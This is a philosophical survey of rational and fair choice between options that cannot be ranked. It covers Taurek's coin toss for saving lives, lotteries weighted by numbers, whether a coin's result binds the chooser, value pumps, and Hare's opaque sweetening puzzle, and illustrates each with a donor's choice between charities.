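The small-improvement test shows that Taurek cannot regard David's death and the other five deaths as equally bad. Suppose the rescuer may be able to save a third person, Cara, along with Bill.

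| Whom the rescuer saves | Ann | Bill | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lives | Dies | Dies |
| Bill | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| Bill and Cara | Dies | Lives | Lives |

Saving Bill and Cara is better than saving Bill alone, because it is better for Cara and worse for nobody. If saving Ann and saving Bill were tied, saving Bill and Cara would also be better than saving Ann. Taurek denies that it is, so he has to treat saving Ann and saving Bill as unranked. The pattern is the same as with the donor's charities, except that the table has a column for each person instead of one for each weighing.

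Taurek's view goes further than the usual examples of unranked options. A large enough improvement to charity A would make it better than B on both weighings, but Taurek would still toss the coin however many people joined Bill. This looks more like incomparability than parity. Options on a par are supposed to be close in value, and it is hard to see how saving one life could be close in value to saving fifty.

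Taurek wants a fair coin specifically, to show equal concern for each person rather than to break a tie. Ruth Chang, by contrast, would say that someone choosing between incomparable options can only pick one arbitrarily, and that any method of picking is as good as another.

### Must an added life break the tie?

Kamm and Thomas Scanlon have tried to show, without adding up anyone's claims, that a rescuer should save Bill and Cara rather than Ann. Ann's claim balances Bill's. If the rescuer still tosses a coin when Cara is there too, Cara can object that the rescuer is doing exactly what they would have done without her. The rescuer must let her life break the tie to give it any weight of its own.

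This argument assumes that saving Ann and saving Bill are tied. If they are unranked instead, an added life may leave them unranked, just as a few more operations did not make charity A better than charity B. Taurek can also reply that Cara does count when the rescuer tosses a coin, since the toss gives her a 50% chance of living. *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* concludes that saving the smaller group is fair even by Kamm's and Scanlon's own standards.

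Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, makes a different objection, although he does not side with Taurek. Cara's claim alone would only balance Ann's. It can tip the scales only if Bill's claim is already on Cara's side, so the two claims outweigh Ann's only in combination. If so, the argument adds up claims after all. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, responds to this criticism by returning to the ideas of balancing and tie-breaking.

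The objection is a problem only for people who want to save the greater number without adding up different people's losses. People who accept adding can say that two deaths are worse than one.

### Can someone consistently refuse to count?

In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka asks whether Taurek's kind of view is coherent. He describes a sceptic who rejects any duty to save the larger of two separate groups but would save two people rather than only one of those two. Suppose a rescuer has a drug that can save any one of Ann, Bill and Cara. The rescuer is about to save Ann, but then finds a herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two of them. The sceptic says that the rescuer should now save two. But if Bill and Cara then become the only pair who can be saved, the sceptic says that the rescuer may save Ann alone.

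Otsuka finds no contradiction in this apparent wavering. Saving Ann alone was wrong only because the rescuer could have saved someone else with her, and that is no longer possible. Options often become maximal in this way, when a better alternative is removed. In the holiday example, the plain safari was ruled out only by the safari with $50, so it would become acceptable again if the sponsor withdrew the money.

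Otsuka's other example is a stronger objection. A disease has paralysed all four limbs of each of four people, and the sceptic has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth person, each pill restores one limb.

| Plan | The first three people | The fourth person |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | All three regain two limbs | Regains none |
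| (ii) | Two regain two limbs, one regains none | Regains one limb |
| (iii) | One regains two limbs, two regain none | Regains two limbs |
| (iv) | None regains any | Regains three limbs |

The sceptic compares people one pair at a time and prefers to give the larger benefit when other things are equal. Moving from plan (iv) to (iii) takes one limb from the fourth person and restores two to someone else, so (iii) is better. For the same reason, (ii) is better than (iii) and (i) is better than (ii). But when the sceptic compares (iv) with (i), the fourth person would gain three limbs from (iv), while each of the other three would gain only two from (i). The sceptic refuses to add up the gains of the three, so (iv) is better than (i), and every plan is worse than some other plan.

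A coin toss cannot help here, because every option in such a cycle is worse than another, which leaves no maximal options to toss between. Otsuka concedes that ordinary views that count people can also produce cycles, for example in a series of choices that each spare twice as many people a slightly milder pain. But those cycles need many tiny steps, among which a mistake may go unnoticed, while the cycle with the pills needs only four plans.

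Taurek can avoid this problem by giving up the comparisons between pairs, and his argument about the arm suggests that he does. But he then has to say that a rescuer need not save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm, which is hard to accept. *Don't Count on Taurek* rejects Otsuka's argument but develops a similar one, and concludes that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices.

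### Lotteries weighted by numbers

A proportional lottery, in which a group's chance of being saved depends on its size, is a compromise between tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. *Don't Count on Taurek* names Kamm, Timmermann and Peterson among those who have discussed such lotteries. They differ from the lotteries Broome recommends for unequal claims, because here everyone's claim is equally strong and only the group sizes differ.

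*Is Saving More Lives Always Better?* describes a case with one person on rock X, five on rock Y, and a boat without enough fuel to reach both. Suppose the rescuer draws one of the six names at random and goes to that person's rock. If the name belongs to someone on rock Y, the rescuer saves all five people there, because leaving the other four behind would help nobody. The person on rock X therefore has a one in six chance of being saved, and each person on rock Y has a five in six chance.

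| What the rescuer does | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Draws a name | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |
| Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

The last figure for the draw is one-sixth of 1 plus five-sixths of 5, or 26/6. Compared with saving the five, drawing a name loses two-thirds of a life on average and tossing a coin loses two lives. With *n* people on rock Y, the average loss from the draw is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) lives, which is always less than one, while the average loss from the coin is (*n* − 1)/2, which keeps growing as *n* rises. When *n* is 50, the draw loses about 0.96 of a life and the coin loses 24.5 lives.

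A weighted lottery gives a larger group a better chance of being helped, but does not guarantee that it will be. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, answers objections by Scanlon and Iwao Hirose and defends such lotteries by appeal to fairness and Pareto-optimality, the principle that one should not pass up a benefit to some people that leaves no one else worse off. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe weighted lotteries as balancing comparative fairness with absolute fairness.

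Broome rejects the compromise. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between five people and one, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing, because the greater good overrides fairness. He has a point about the draw, since the six people have equal claims but one of them gets only a fifth of the others' chance. But his answer gives the person on rock X no chance at all. In a choice between 100 people and 101, it would seem harsh to give the smaller group no chance for the sake of one extra life.

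The people might see it differently if they could agree on a rule before knowing who would be on which rock. Each would then have an 83% chance of surviving if the rescuer saved the five, 72% with the draw and 50% with the coin. That is a good reason to adopt a policy of saving the larger group, though it will not console the person on rock X, who already knows where they are.

*Is Effective Altruism fundamentally flawed?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Taurek's coin toss to giving. It asks why we should help Susie and Amy rather than give them and Bob an equal chance, when neither woman would suffer more than Bob. Suppose a donor can fund one clinic that would cure 1,100 people or another that would cure 1,000 people of the same disease. Tossing a coin would cure 50 fewer people on average than funding the first clinic. A lottery weighted by numbers would do little better,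 curing about 48 fewer. The average loss from a weighted lottery stays below one person, however large the larger group, only when the smaller group is a single person. If numbers count at all, the donor should fund the first clinic unless some other reason favours the second.

### When fairness gives a donor no reason to toss

Fairness supports a toss only if the people waiting have claims on the person choosing. A hospital has duties to all its patients, so Ann and Bill could complain if its staff simply picked one of them. A private donor's position is less clear. The patients at both charities need help badly, but as the onion example shows, need alone does not give someone a claim on a particular stranger. The donor may toss a coin for the patients' sake but probably does not have to, unless the donor has a duty to both groups, such as one created by a promise. A foundation with a legal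 duty to serve both groups is in a position closer to the hospital's.

The claims also have to be equal, or nearly so. With sight and depression, it may be impossible to say which claim is stronger. Suppose that on one weighing, a patient's claim at charity A has a strength of 10 and a patient's claim at charity B has a strength of 6, while on another the strengths are 5 and 9. Chances in proportion to these strengths would give A's patient 10/16, or about 63%, on the first weighing and 5/14, or about 36%, on the second. An even toss lies between the two, so it is reasonable, but a draw at 55 to 45 would be no less fair. Requiring exactly equal chances would treat unranked claims as if they were tied.

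Finally, a lottery is owed only if the options would help different people. If a donor can give a village either a well or a clinic, and every family would use whichever it got, then in Diamond's terms each family benefits under both policies. A lottery therefore doesn't give anyone a chance they would otherwise lack. The same is true when a doctor chooses between two treatments for one patient. The donor or the doctor may still toss a coin to end their deliberation, but they could just as well pick arbitrarily or use a biased coin.

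In many real choices, the groups who could be helped partly overlap. If the well would serve the north and centre of the village, and the clinic would serve the centre and south, families in the centre benefit either way. Only families in the north and south have competing claims, so a toss would be for their sake.

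## Does the decision stay settled after the coin has landed?

When a donor assigns heads to charity A and tails to charity B, a coin that lands heads does not make A any better. If the two were unranked before the toss, they still are, so the donor seems as free to ignore the result as to follow it.

The toss would be rather pointless if the donor were free to disregard the result. Suppose the donor tosses again whenever the coin selects A. Allowing one extra toss raises B's chance from 1/2 to 3/4, a second raises it to 7/8, and if the donor is willing to keep tossing indefinitely, B is bound to win. Yet each time, the donor has only turned down a gift they had no decisive reason to make.

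Whether the donor will regret the result depends on why they tossed the coin. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that under standard decision theory, nobody who tosses between tied options can regret the result, because each option is worth exactly as much as the toss. But people who think the toss is better than either option will wish they could toss again once the coin lands, because they now have something they liked less than the toss.

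### A second toss for the loser

The best-known example is in the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has two children and one treat that she cannot divide. She does not mind which child gets it but, like Diamond, she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving it to either. The coin selects her daughter. Her son then reminds her that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

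The son has a serious argument. His mother can still either give the treat to his sister or toss a coin, and when she last faced that choice, she preferred to toss. If her preferences have not changed, she should toss again after every toss, and nobody will ever get the treat. The argument relies on what decision theorists call separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, not on how the person came to face the choice.

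Machina responds by rejecting separability. On his view, a chance that someone has had and lost is used up but still relevant. The son had a half-chance of the treat, and that still counts when his mother considers how she has treated him. Giving the treat to his sister now completes a fair procedure, whereas giving it to her at the start would have favoured her.

Richard Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, add that a second toss would undo the equality the first one created. If the mother tosses again only when her daughter wins, the daughter has to win twice, so her chance falls to 1/4. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that each extra bit of chance is worth less than the one before, so a 1/2 chance of the treat is worth more than half the treat. If a child's chance were worth its square root, for example, a 1/2 chance would be worth about 0.71 of the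 treat.

| What the mother does | Daughter's chance | Son's chance | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to her daughter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Tosses again if her daughter wins | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |

By this calculation, a single toss is better than adding a second toss that favours one child, but no better than tossing again whoever wins the first time. If the mother did that, both children would still have even chances and the total would stay at 1.41. The first toss would then make no difference, so she might as well have let it decide.

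Someone who accepts separability will not find the table convincing, because it includes a toss that is already over. From now on, the daughter's chance is 1 if the mother keeps to the result and 1/2 if she tosses again. Zollman takes this worry seriously, using the example of a father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert and tosses a coin to treat them equally. Zollman says the toss equalises their prospects only temporarily, and that once it is over, the father and the losing child might both argue that he should toss again.

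Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss a harder case, in which the mother has another son. She can either give him the whole treat or toss a coin between the first two children, with the winner getting a slightly smaller treat. She may think that spreading the chances is worth the small loss. After the toss, though, one child will get everything whatever she does, and the third child would get slightly more than the winner. If she looks only ahead, she will give the third child the treat. She would then be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she fails to carry out the plan she chose at the start.

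Decision theorists distinguish three ways to handle such a conflict. A myopic mother tosses the coin and then abandons her plan. A sophisticated mother foresees that she would abandon it, so she never tosses and gives the other son the whole treat. A resolute mother tosses and keeps to the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson think giving up on tossing is too pessimistic, since people successfully use coins to treat each other fairly all the time. In their view, the toss benefits both children by giving each a chance, and the mother would destroy that benefit if she ignored the result. A mother who cares about fair chances therefore has a reason to keep to the result after the coin lands, and she can foresee that she will.

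They are right that a toss gives people a chance only if the person tossing the coin will act on the result. If the mother was always going to give the treat to her other son, the two children she tossed for never had a chance, however fair the coin. But this is mainly a reason to be reliable. If she tossed sincerely and then unexpectedly changed her mind, the children still had a chance while the coin was in the air. The winner can complain about losing the treat, but not about never having had a chance.

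Another answer is that the winner owns the treat once the coin has landed. The loser then has no claim to it, so there is no reason to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson credit this answer to Nissan-Rozen and consider it compatible with their own.

Many people revisit the decision when they can. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants most often chose the fair option before the uncertainty was resolved, then switched to a different option that looked fair afterwards. Suppose one household already holds ten raffle tickets, and you give all ten of your blue tickets to a second household to make the chances even. Then you learn that the winning ticket is blue. If you can reallocate the blue tickets, splitting them between the households makes the chances even again, but it takes away half of the second household's tickets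 when one of those tickets is sure to win.

People who switch might be inconsistent, or they might care about more than the consequences. The researchers tested this by examining whether participants wanted to commit in advance and what they planned to do in each case. According to a presentation of the experiment, *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, the results strongly support the second explanation. Many people therefore seem to think switching is right, though the second household may still have a complaint.

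### What could make the result binding?

If the winner of a toss owns the treat, the simplest explanation is that everyone agreed to the toss. The result alone isn't enough, because the treat would not become the daughter's if the coin landed heads while her mother was just playing with it.

In *Buy-in Before Randomization* (2022), a parent describes children who think a coin toss is fair until one of them loses. The loser thinks of considerations that everyone had overlooked, such as having had to go first last time. So the parent refuses to toss until both children have agreed to decide randomly and accept the result. With such an agreement, a parent can answer Machina's son without any theory about the value of past chances. It also encourages the children to give their reasons before the toss, when a good one could still make the toss unnecessary.

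A donor could bind themselves in the same way by telling both charities that they will toss a coin and pay the winner. The winning charity could then fairly complain if the donor paid the other one. But a promise needs someone to receive it. Zollman's paper begins with a cartoon character who tosses a coin to decide whether to neglect her duty, then pleads that she "promised the coin". A donor who tosses a coin alone has likewise promised no one anything.

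A donor who gives every year could instead adopt a policy of following every toss, which would stop a hidden liking for B from deciding the matter through repeated tosses. Seamus Bradley defends a similar policy by comparing it to regular exercise. You may have no strong reason to exercise on a given Tuesday, but you benefit from exercising regularly. One lapse does little harm to either policy. The donor's policy is easier to keep, though, because exercise takes effort, while following the coin requires no altruistic sacrifice if A is no worse than B.

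Reopening the decision also has drawbacks. The donor has to think about it again and, if the money has already gone, ask for a refund. Like any slight reason, a small drawback is enough reason to keep the coin's result when the charities are tied, but may not be when they are unranked. A large drawback, such as missing the year-end deadline, would be enough in both cases.

On Ruth Chang's account of commitment, the decision may not stay settled. A donor could respond to heads by committing to the restoration of sight, and so gain a new reason to fund A, but could withdraw that commitment a moment later. In *Hard Choices*, Chang contrasts commitments with resolute choices, which are made in light of the person's past actions and bind them in the future. Leaving a commitment may still have consequences because of what the person did while they had it. In her example, someone who commits to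 a partner may marry them, and will owe alimony after a divorce. Similarly, a donor who told charity A to expect the money has a reason to send it even after their enthusiasm has gone.

Important news can still overturn the result. If the donor learns after the toss that A's clinic has closed, funding A is no longer a maximal option, and the coin toss gives them no reason to fund it anyway.

A private coin toss between unranked charities does not by itself bind the donor. The donor can change their mind once without doing anything wrong, provided nobody was relying on the result. But changing their mind repeatedly can do damage, even when each change seems permissible.

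### How a series of permissible swaps can do harm

Suppose the donor has pledged a gift to charity A, and a surgeon has offered to do a few extra operations for free as long as the pledge stands. This makes the gift A+, which scores 11 and 6. The donor reconsiders, tosses a coin between A+ and B, and moves the pledge to B, so the surgeon withdraws the offer. A week later the donor reconsiders again, tosses a coin between B and A, and moves the pledge back to A.

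| Step | First weighing | Second weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Start with A+ | 11 | 6 |
| Give up A+ for B | 6 (down 5) | 9 (up 3) |
| Give up B for A | 10 (up 4) | 5 (down 4) |
| Overall change | Down 1 | Down 1 |

Neither swap was for a worse gift, since each gained on one weighing at least part of what it lost on the other. Yet the donor ends up with A, which is worse than A+ on both weighings. Philosophers call such a series a value pump, or a money pump if the losses are financial. A donor who tosses a fair coin at both steps will end up with A a quarter of the time.

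The donor could then swap A for B again, and B for a slightly worse gift to A. With these scores, the pump can go on until the gift to A scores 7 and 2, four points below A+ on each weighing. It must eventually stop, because a gift to A that scored below 6 on the first weighing would be worse than B on both.

Exact ties never allow this. If B were exactly as good as A, then A+ would be better than B, so the donor should refuse the first swap. If B were exactly as good as A+, then B would be better than A, so the donor should refuse the second.

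The problem can arise even if the donor does not change their mind. Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden that uses the two holidays. One box holds tickets for a safari and another holds tickets for a scuba holiday. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box to keep. You cannot rank the holidays, and adding $50 to one does not change that, so either box seems permissible on both days. But if you put the money in the safari box and then keep the scuba box, you get the scuba holiday without the $50, when you could have had both by putting the money in the scuba box.

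A donor would face the same problem if a sponsor offered to add £50 for whichever charity the donor named on Monday, but only if the donor also gave to it on Tuesday. A donor who tossed a coin each day would lose the £50 half the time, which could be avoided by tossing once and using the result on both days.

### Do earlier choices restrict later ones?

Chang responds to value pumps by restricting what the donor may do next. If A and B are on a par, the donor may normally choose either. But a donor who has chosen B over A+ may not then choose A over B. Chang sees no paradox in this, because whether a choice is permissible can depend on earlier choices.

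Chang also uses the restriction to argue that parity has a distinctive role in practical reason. People may choose either of two equally good options whatever else they have chosen, but when options are on a par, they may choose either one only given certain assumptions about their other choices. She accepts that value pumps can also arise between incomparable options, but says that reason does not determine what to choose in those cases. That does not help a donor who cannot tell whether the charities are on a par or incomparable, and who would lose the same extra operations either way.

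If people can undo their commitments at any time, the restriction also has to come from something other than commitments. A donor could commit to relieving suffering and swap A+ for B, then lose interest, commit to restoring sight, and swap B for A. Each swap would fit the donor's commitment at the time.

Bradley develops Chang's restriction by denying that every maximal option is permissible. On this account, a person's preferences decide the choice when one option is at least as good as all the others. When no option is, the person needs a procedure for picking one, and some procedures are more rational than others. A good procedure never leads to a result worse than another the person could have had. In Hedden's puzzle, putting the money in the safari box on Monday already commits the person to taking that box on Tuesday, much as making a statement commits them to whatever follows from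 it. Unlike Chang's commitments, this one comes automatically with the choice.

The two weighings show why such a procedure is necessary. Before the first swap, A is worse than A+ on both weighings, so neither supports ending up with A. Once A+ is no longer available, the first weighing supports A, which scores 10 points against 6 for B. The donor no longer has the same grounds for rejecting A, although A has not improved.

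Critics of plans object that past decisions should not change what is rational now. Bradley reports the philosopher Adam Elga's objection that two people with the same options and preferences would face different requirements if only one of them had made a plan. Katie Steele and Stefánsson ask what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences to follow an earlier plan. Their objection does not apply to the donor, who has no preference between A and B for the earlier choice to override. Elga's does, and it is the basis of a more thorough attack on restrictions.

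### Is the loss irrational?

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* presents three principles that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. If no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will end worse than another available series than to make a series that you do not know will end worse.
2. If one series of choices is more rational than another, at least one of the individual choices in it must be more rational too.
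3. When only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational than another only if a comparison of the options now available favours it.

Two donors who are both choosing between A and B illustrate the conflict. The first earlier gave up A+ for B. The second earlier gave up B+ for A, where B+ is a slightly improved gift to B that scores 7 and 10.

| What the donor gave up | What the donor has now | What leads to a loss | What the first two principles favour |
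|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | B | Switching to A | B |
| B+ | A | Switching to B | A |

By the first principle, a series of choices that ends in a loss is less rational than one that avoids it. By the second, the difference must lie in the final choice, since the earlier choice is the same whether or not the donor switches. So B must be the more rational choice for the first donor, and A for the second. But by the third principle, the comparison between A and B would have to favour B in one case and A in the other. This is impossible because the gifts are the same in both cases.

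The paper gives up the first principle. It argues that restrictions like Chang's rest on the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of letting unrecoverable past costs influence what you do now. In its example, Hillary has paid for half a canal. If she would not think it worth finishing a half-canal that nature had provided, the money she has spent is no reason to finish this one. Similarly, a donor who gave up A+ to get B has the same options as a donor who inherited a pledge to B. If the second donor may switch to A, the paper's reasoning implies that the first may too.

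One could reply that people usually condemn the sunk cost fallacy because it leads to worse choices, whereas keeping B is no worse than switching to A. The paper accepts that the donor may use the past to decide between A and B, just as they may use a coin, but denies that they must.

A second argument compares one person at two times to two people. Suppose two parents with identical preferences are choosing for their child. The first parent chooses A or B. The second can either keep that option or replace it with a slightly worse version of the other one. If the first parent chooses A and the second replaces it with the worse version of B, the child gets less than if the first had chosen B and the second had kept it. But neither parent could have got a better result by changing only their own choice, so the paper concludes that neither was less rational for choosing as they did. It draws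 the same conclusion about one person who makes both choices.

This is a good defence against the charge that one of the swaps must be irrational, but it is less reassuring about the series as a whole. Two sensible parents would agree in advance that the second should keep whatever the first had chosen, because then the child never gets an inferior version and the parents lose nothing by their own standards. A donor acting alone can adopt the same rule. The paper also assumes that the person cannot settle the matter by an act of will, so its argument does not cover a donor who makes a commitment of Chang's kind and keeps it.

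It may not matter much to the donor whether the loss counts as irrational, since patients miss their operations even if every decision along the way was permissible. If the donor foresees both swaps, A is not a maximal result, because A+ is available and better. The donor therefore has an altruistic reason to follow a rule that avoids this outcome, such as recording the options they turn down and never accepting anything worse than one of them. If they could not have foreseen the second offer, the loss is more like bad luck, although remembering A+ could still help them avoid it.

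### Do value pumps show that every pair has a ranking?

Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue for a stronger conclusion, that a rational person's preferences must rank every pair of options. He thinks that if missing rankings allow people to make a series of choices that guarantees a loss, the missing rankings are at fault. Bradley reports that Elga and Martin Peterson also deny that rational preferences can leave options unranked.

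DiGiovanni, who argues that impartial altruistic reasons leave all actions unranked, replies that Gustafsson's argument assumes separability, which requires the donor to judge the swap from B to A as if they had never held A+. Under that assumption nothing prevents the loss, but a donor who may take the past into account can refuse the second swap without ranking A against B. DiGiovanni considers separability much less plausible than the reasons for thinking that some options are unranked.

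The case of Machina's mother supports that reply. Separability would require her to keep tossing forever, and most people would agree with her that one toss was enough. Defenders of separability can still count the fair toss as part of the outcome, as they can in Diamond's example, so her case does not refute separability in general. Bradley and Stefánsson note that the mother can then keep to the result without formally violating separability. The donor is harder to defend in this way. A gift to A does the patients the same amount of good whether or not the donor once held A+, so a finer description of the outcome would have to include something other than that good.

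Even if Gustafsson is right that the donor would be safer with a complete ranking, the possibility of a value pump does not show which ranking is correct. The donor could avoid every pump by always following the first weighing, or by always following the second. The two policies would send the money to different charities, and avoiding pumps gives the donor no reason to prefer either.

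## If the outcome is uncertain, can a small improvement rule out an option?

When a donor cannot rank gifts to charities A and B but knows what each will achieve, a small bonus to A does not rule out giving to B. A bonus can matter more when the donor does not know which charity a choice will fund.

In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare considers someone who has no preference between two items, A and B, and would still have none if either came with a small bonus. Bales, Cohen and Handfield quote his puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds A and which holds B. A second toss decides which box also gets a dollar, say the right one. The person sees where the dollar goes but doesn't know which item is in which box, and may keep one box.

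In the donor's version, a coin toss has determined which of two sealed envelopes holds a pledge to charity A and which holds a pledge to charity B. A sponsor then adds a bonus to the right-hand envelope, worth one point on each weighing, whichever charity is inside. The donor can send only one envelope.

| How the coin fell | Right envelope, with the bonus | Left envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ (11 and 6) | B (6 and 9) |
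| Tails | B+ (7 and 10) | A (10 and 5) |
| Average | 9 and 8 | 8 and 7 |

On average, the right envelope scores one point higher than the left on both weighings. But whichever way the coin fell, the two gifts are unranked. A does better than B+ on the first weighing, and B does better than A+ on the second.

### Same chances, better gifts

Hare gives arguments on both sides but leans towards the view that the person must take the dollar. The simplest argument for this view is that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and the person knows of no reason to take the left one.

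Another argument starts from an easier case. Suppose there is only one envelope, which contains a pledge to A or B depending on a coin toss, and the donor can send it with or without the bonus. Obviously they should send it with the bonus, because that gives them an even chance of funding A+ or B+ instead of an even chance of funding A or B. The two-envelope puzzle offers the same chances of the same gifts. If only those chances matter, the donor must take the bonus there too.

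Decision theorists call the underlying principle stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible result, it is at least as likely to produce something at least that good, and for some results it is more likely to. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example with money. A gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though the second pays more on tails. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that the principle still applies when some of the results are unranked.

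The right envelope passes this test. Both envelopes give the donor a 1/2 chance of a gift at least as good as A and a 1/2 chance of one at least as good as B. But only the right envelope offers any chance of a gift at least as good as A+ or B+.

Hare turns the idea into a general theory, "prospectism", which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under some coherent way of filling the gaps in a person's ranking. If the donor fills the gaps by giving the first weighing a share *w*, the right envelope has an expected value of 8 + *w* and the left one 7 + *w*. The right envelope's expected value is one point higher whatever *w* is, so prospectism forbids choosing the left one.

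### The case for ignoring the bonus

The donor also knows that if they opened both envelopes, they would have no preference between them. It is strange to require a choice that they know they would see no need to make if fully informed. Hare finds this argument powerful too.

Bales and colleagues defend it with a principle they call Competitiveness. An option is competitive if its result is no worse than any alternative's, however things turn out, and competitive options are always permissible. With two envelopes, sending the left one is competitive because its result is never worse than that of sending the right one. The one-envelope puzzle is different because sending the envelope without the bonus is certain to do less good than sending the same envelope with it.

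In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Schoenfield (2014) defends a similar constraint and argues that every earlier decision theory for options on a par violates it. A decision theory is meant to help people get better results, and the donor is certain that the right envelope does not hold a better gift than the left.

Bales and colleagues deny that the dollar is the kind of reason Hare's first argument needs. People prefer having a dollar when other things are equal, but here the dollar comes with a different item. In their example, someone has lost all their clothes in a fire, and a charity offers them a choice of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop.

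| Coin | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Suit voucher, a suit and a dollar | Casual voucher and a suit |
| Tails | Casual voucher and a dollar | Suit voucher |

This person wants a casual wardrobe and one suit for important meetings, so the left box gives by far the best result if the coin lands heads. Both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, but only the right one has a dollar. If we counted these items separately, we would mistakenly favour the right box because of the dollar.

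The example shows that reasons can't always be counted item by item, because some things are worth more together. But it doesn't justify giving up the bonus in the original puzzle. The sponsor's bonus is worth the same whichever charity receives it, and stochastic dominance doesn't recommend the wrong box in the clothing example, because only the left box can produce the best result.

They also object that Hare's requirement is fragile. Suppose A goes into the right envelope only if a die lands on six. On one weighing, the right envelope averages about 7.7 and the left 9.3. On the other, the right averages about 9.3 and the left 5.7. Each envelope has the higher average on one weighing, so prospectism now permits either. In the one-envelope puzzle, by contrast, the odds don't affect whether the donor should add the bonus.

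This seems less odd given that sending the right envelope is now mostly a way of funding B, and sending the left one is mostly a way of funding A. The donor is almost back to choosing between known gifts, where a small bonus does not settle the choice. The odds don't have to be exactly even for the right envelope to be better on both weighings. With these scores, the chance that it contains A only has to be between 3/8 and 5/8.

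### Why full information is a poor guide

The full-information argument assumes that people may adopt in advance any attitude they know they would have if fully informed. Francis and Gustafsson show that this is not always true. Suppose one gamble pays a prize on heads and another pays the same prize on tails. You know that after the toss you will prefer one gamble to the other, but beforehand you should be indifferent. Similarly, if you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, you know that one of the bets would turn out better than not betting, but it may still be irrational to bet.

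They also explain where the value of the right envelope comes from. If the coin fell heads, taking the right envelope instead of the left gains five points on the first weighing and loses three on the second. If it fell tails, it loses three on the first and gains five on the second. The donor has no overall preference in either case, but the gains and losses remain. Because the two cases are equally likely, the right envelope gains an average of one point on each weighing. A donor who considers only which gift is better overall in each case ignores what makes the gifts good.

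Ryan Doody defends prospectism against the charge that it requires options that cannot turn out better than the alternatives. But in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, he argues that it can even require an option that cannot turn out better and might turn out worse, which he considers a worse problem. We can illustrate this with the donor's scores and a draw that has three equally likely results.

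| Result of the draw | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ (11 and 6) | 10.5 and 5.5 |
| 2 | B (6 and 9) | 11.5 and 6.5 |
| 3 | A (10 and 5) | 6.5 and 9.5 |
| Average | 9 and 6.7 | 9.5 and 7.2 |

The first plan does better on result 1, and the plans are unranked on the other two results. Prospectism still requires the second plan, because its average is half a point higher on both weighings.

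That is uncomfortable, but the alternative is worse. If unranked results count for nothing, the first plan should be preferable because of its one clear win. Francis and Gustafsson show that this reasoning leads in a circle. Suppose plan X produces A+, B and A on results 1, 2 and 3, plan Y produces A, A+ and B, and plan Z produces B, A and A+. X beats Y on result 1, Y beats Z on result 2, and Z beats X on result 3, while the other two results in each comparison are unranked. Someone who reasoned this way would prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

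Francis and Gustafsson also offer a direct argument for taking the bonus. Its crucial step is to show that a donor should not mind which side of a fair coin funds A and which funds B. They start with pairs that everyone can rank. A gift to A is better in every way than letting the money lapse, so it should not matter whether heads funds A and tails lets the money lapse, or the reverse. The same goes for B. They then consider four plans based on a draw with three equally likely results.

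| Plan | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | B | A |
| 3 | B | Nothing | A |
| 4 | B | A | Nothing |

Each plan differs from the one before only by swapping "nothing" with one of the gifts, so the donor should be indifferent between plans 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. By transitivity, they should also be indifferent between plans 1 and 4, which differ only by swapping A and B. If that swap makes no difference, the donor can treat the left envelope as if it contained A on heads and B on tails. The right envelope is then better whichever way the coin falls.

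The argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which lets people ignore any case in which two plans have the same result. Some philosophers reject that principle and so can resist the conclusion. But the argument never assumes that A and B can be compared, which makes it persuasive to people who think they can't. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents an impossibility result showing that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy a handful of independently plausible constraints. Every theory therefore has to give up something plausible, and the permission to forgo the bonus seems one of the less serious losses.

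### Negative dominance

A more cautious principle lets the donor count the bonus but still limits when averages can make one gamble better than another. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls it Negative Dominance. It holds that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one possible result of the other. The right envelope meets this condition because A+ is better than A. Lederman proves that the principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, whereas Competitiveness is not.

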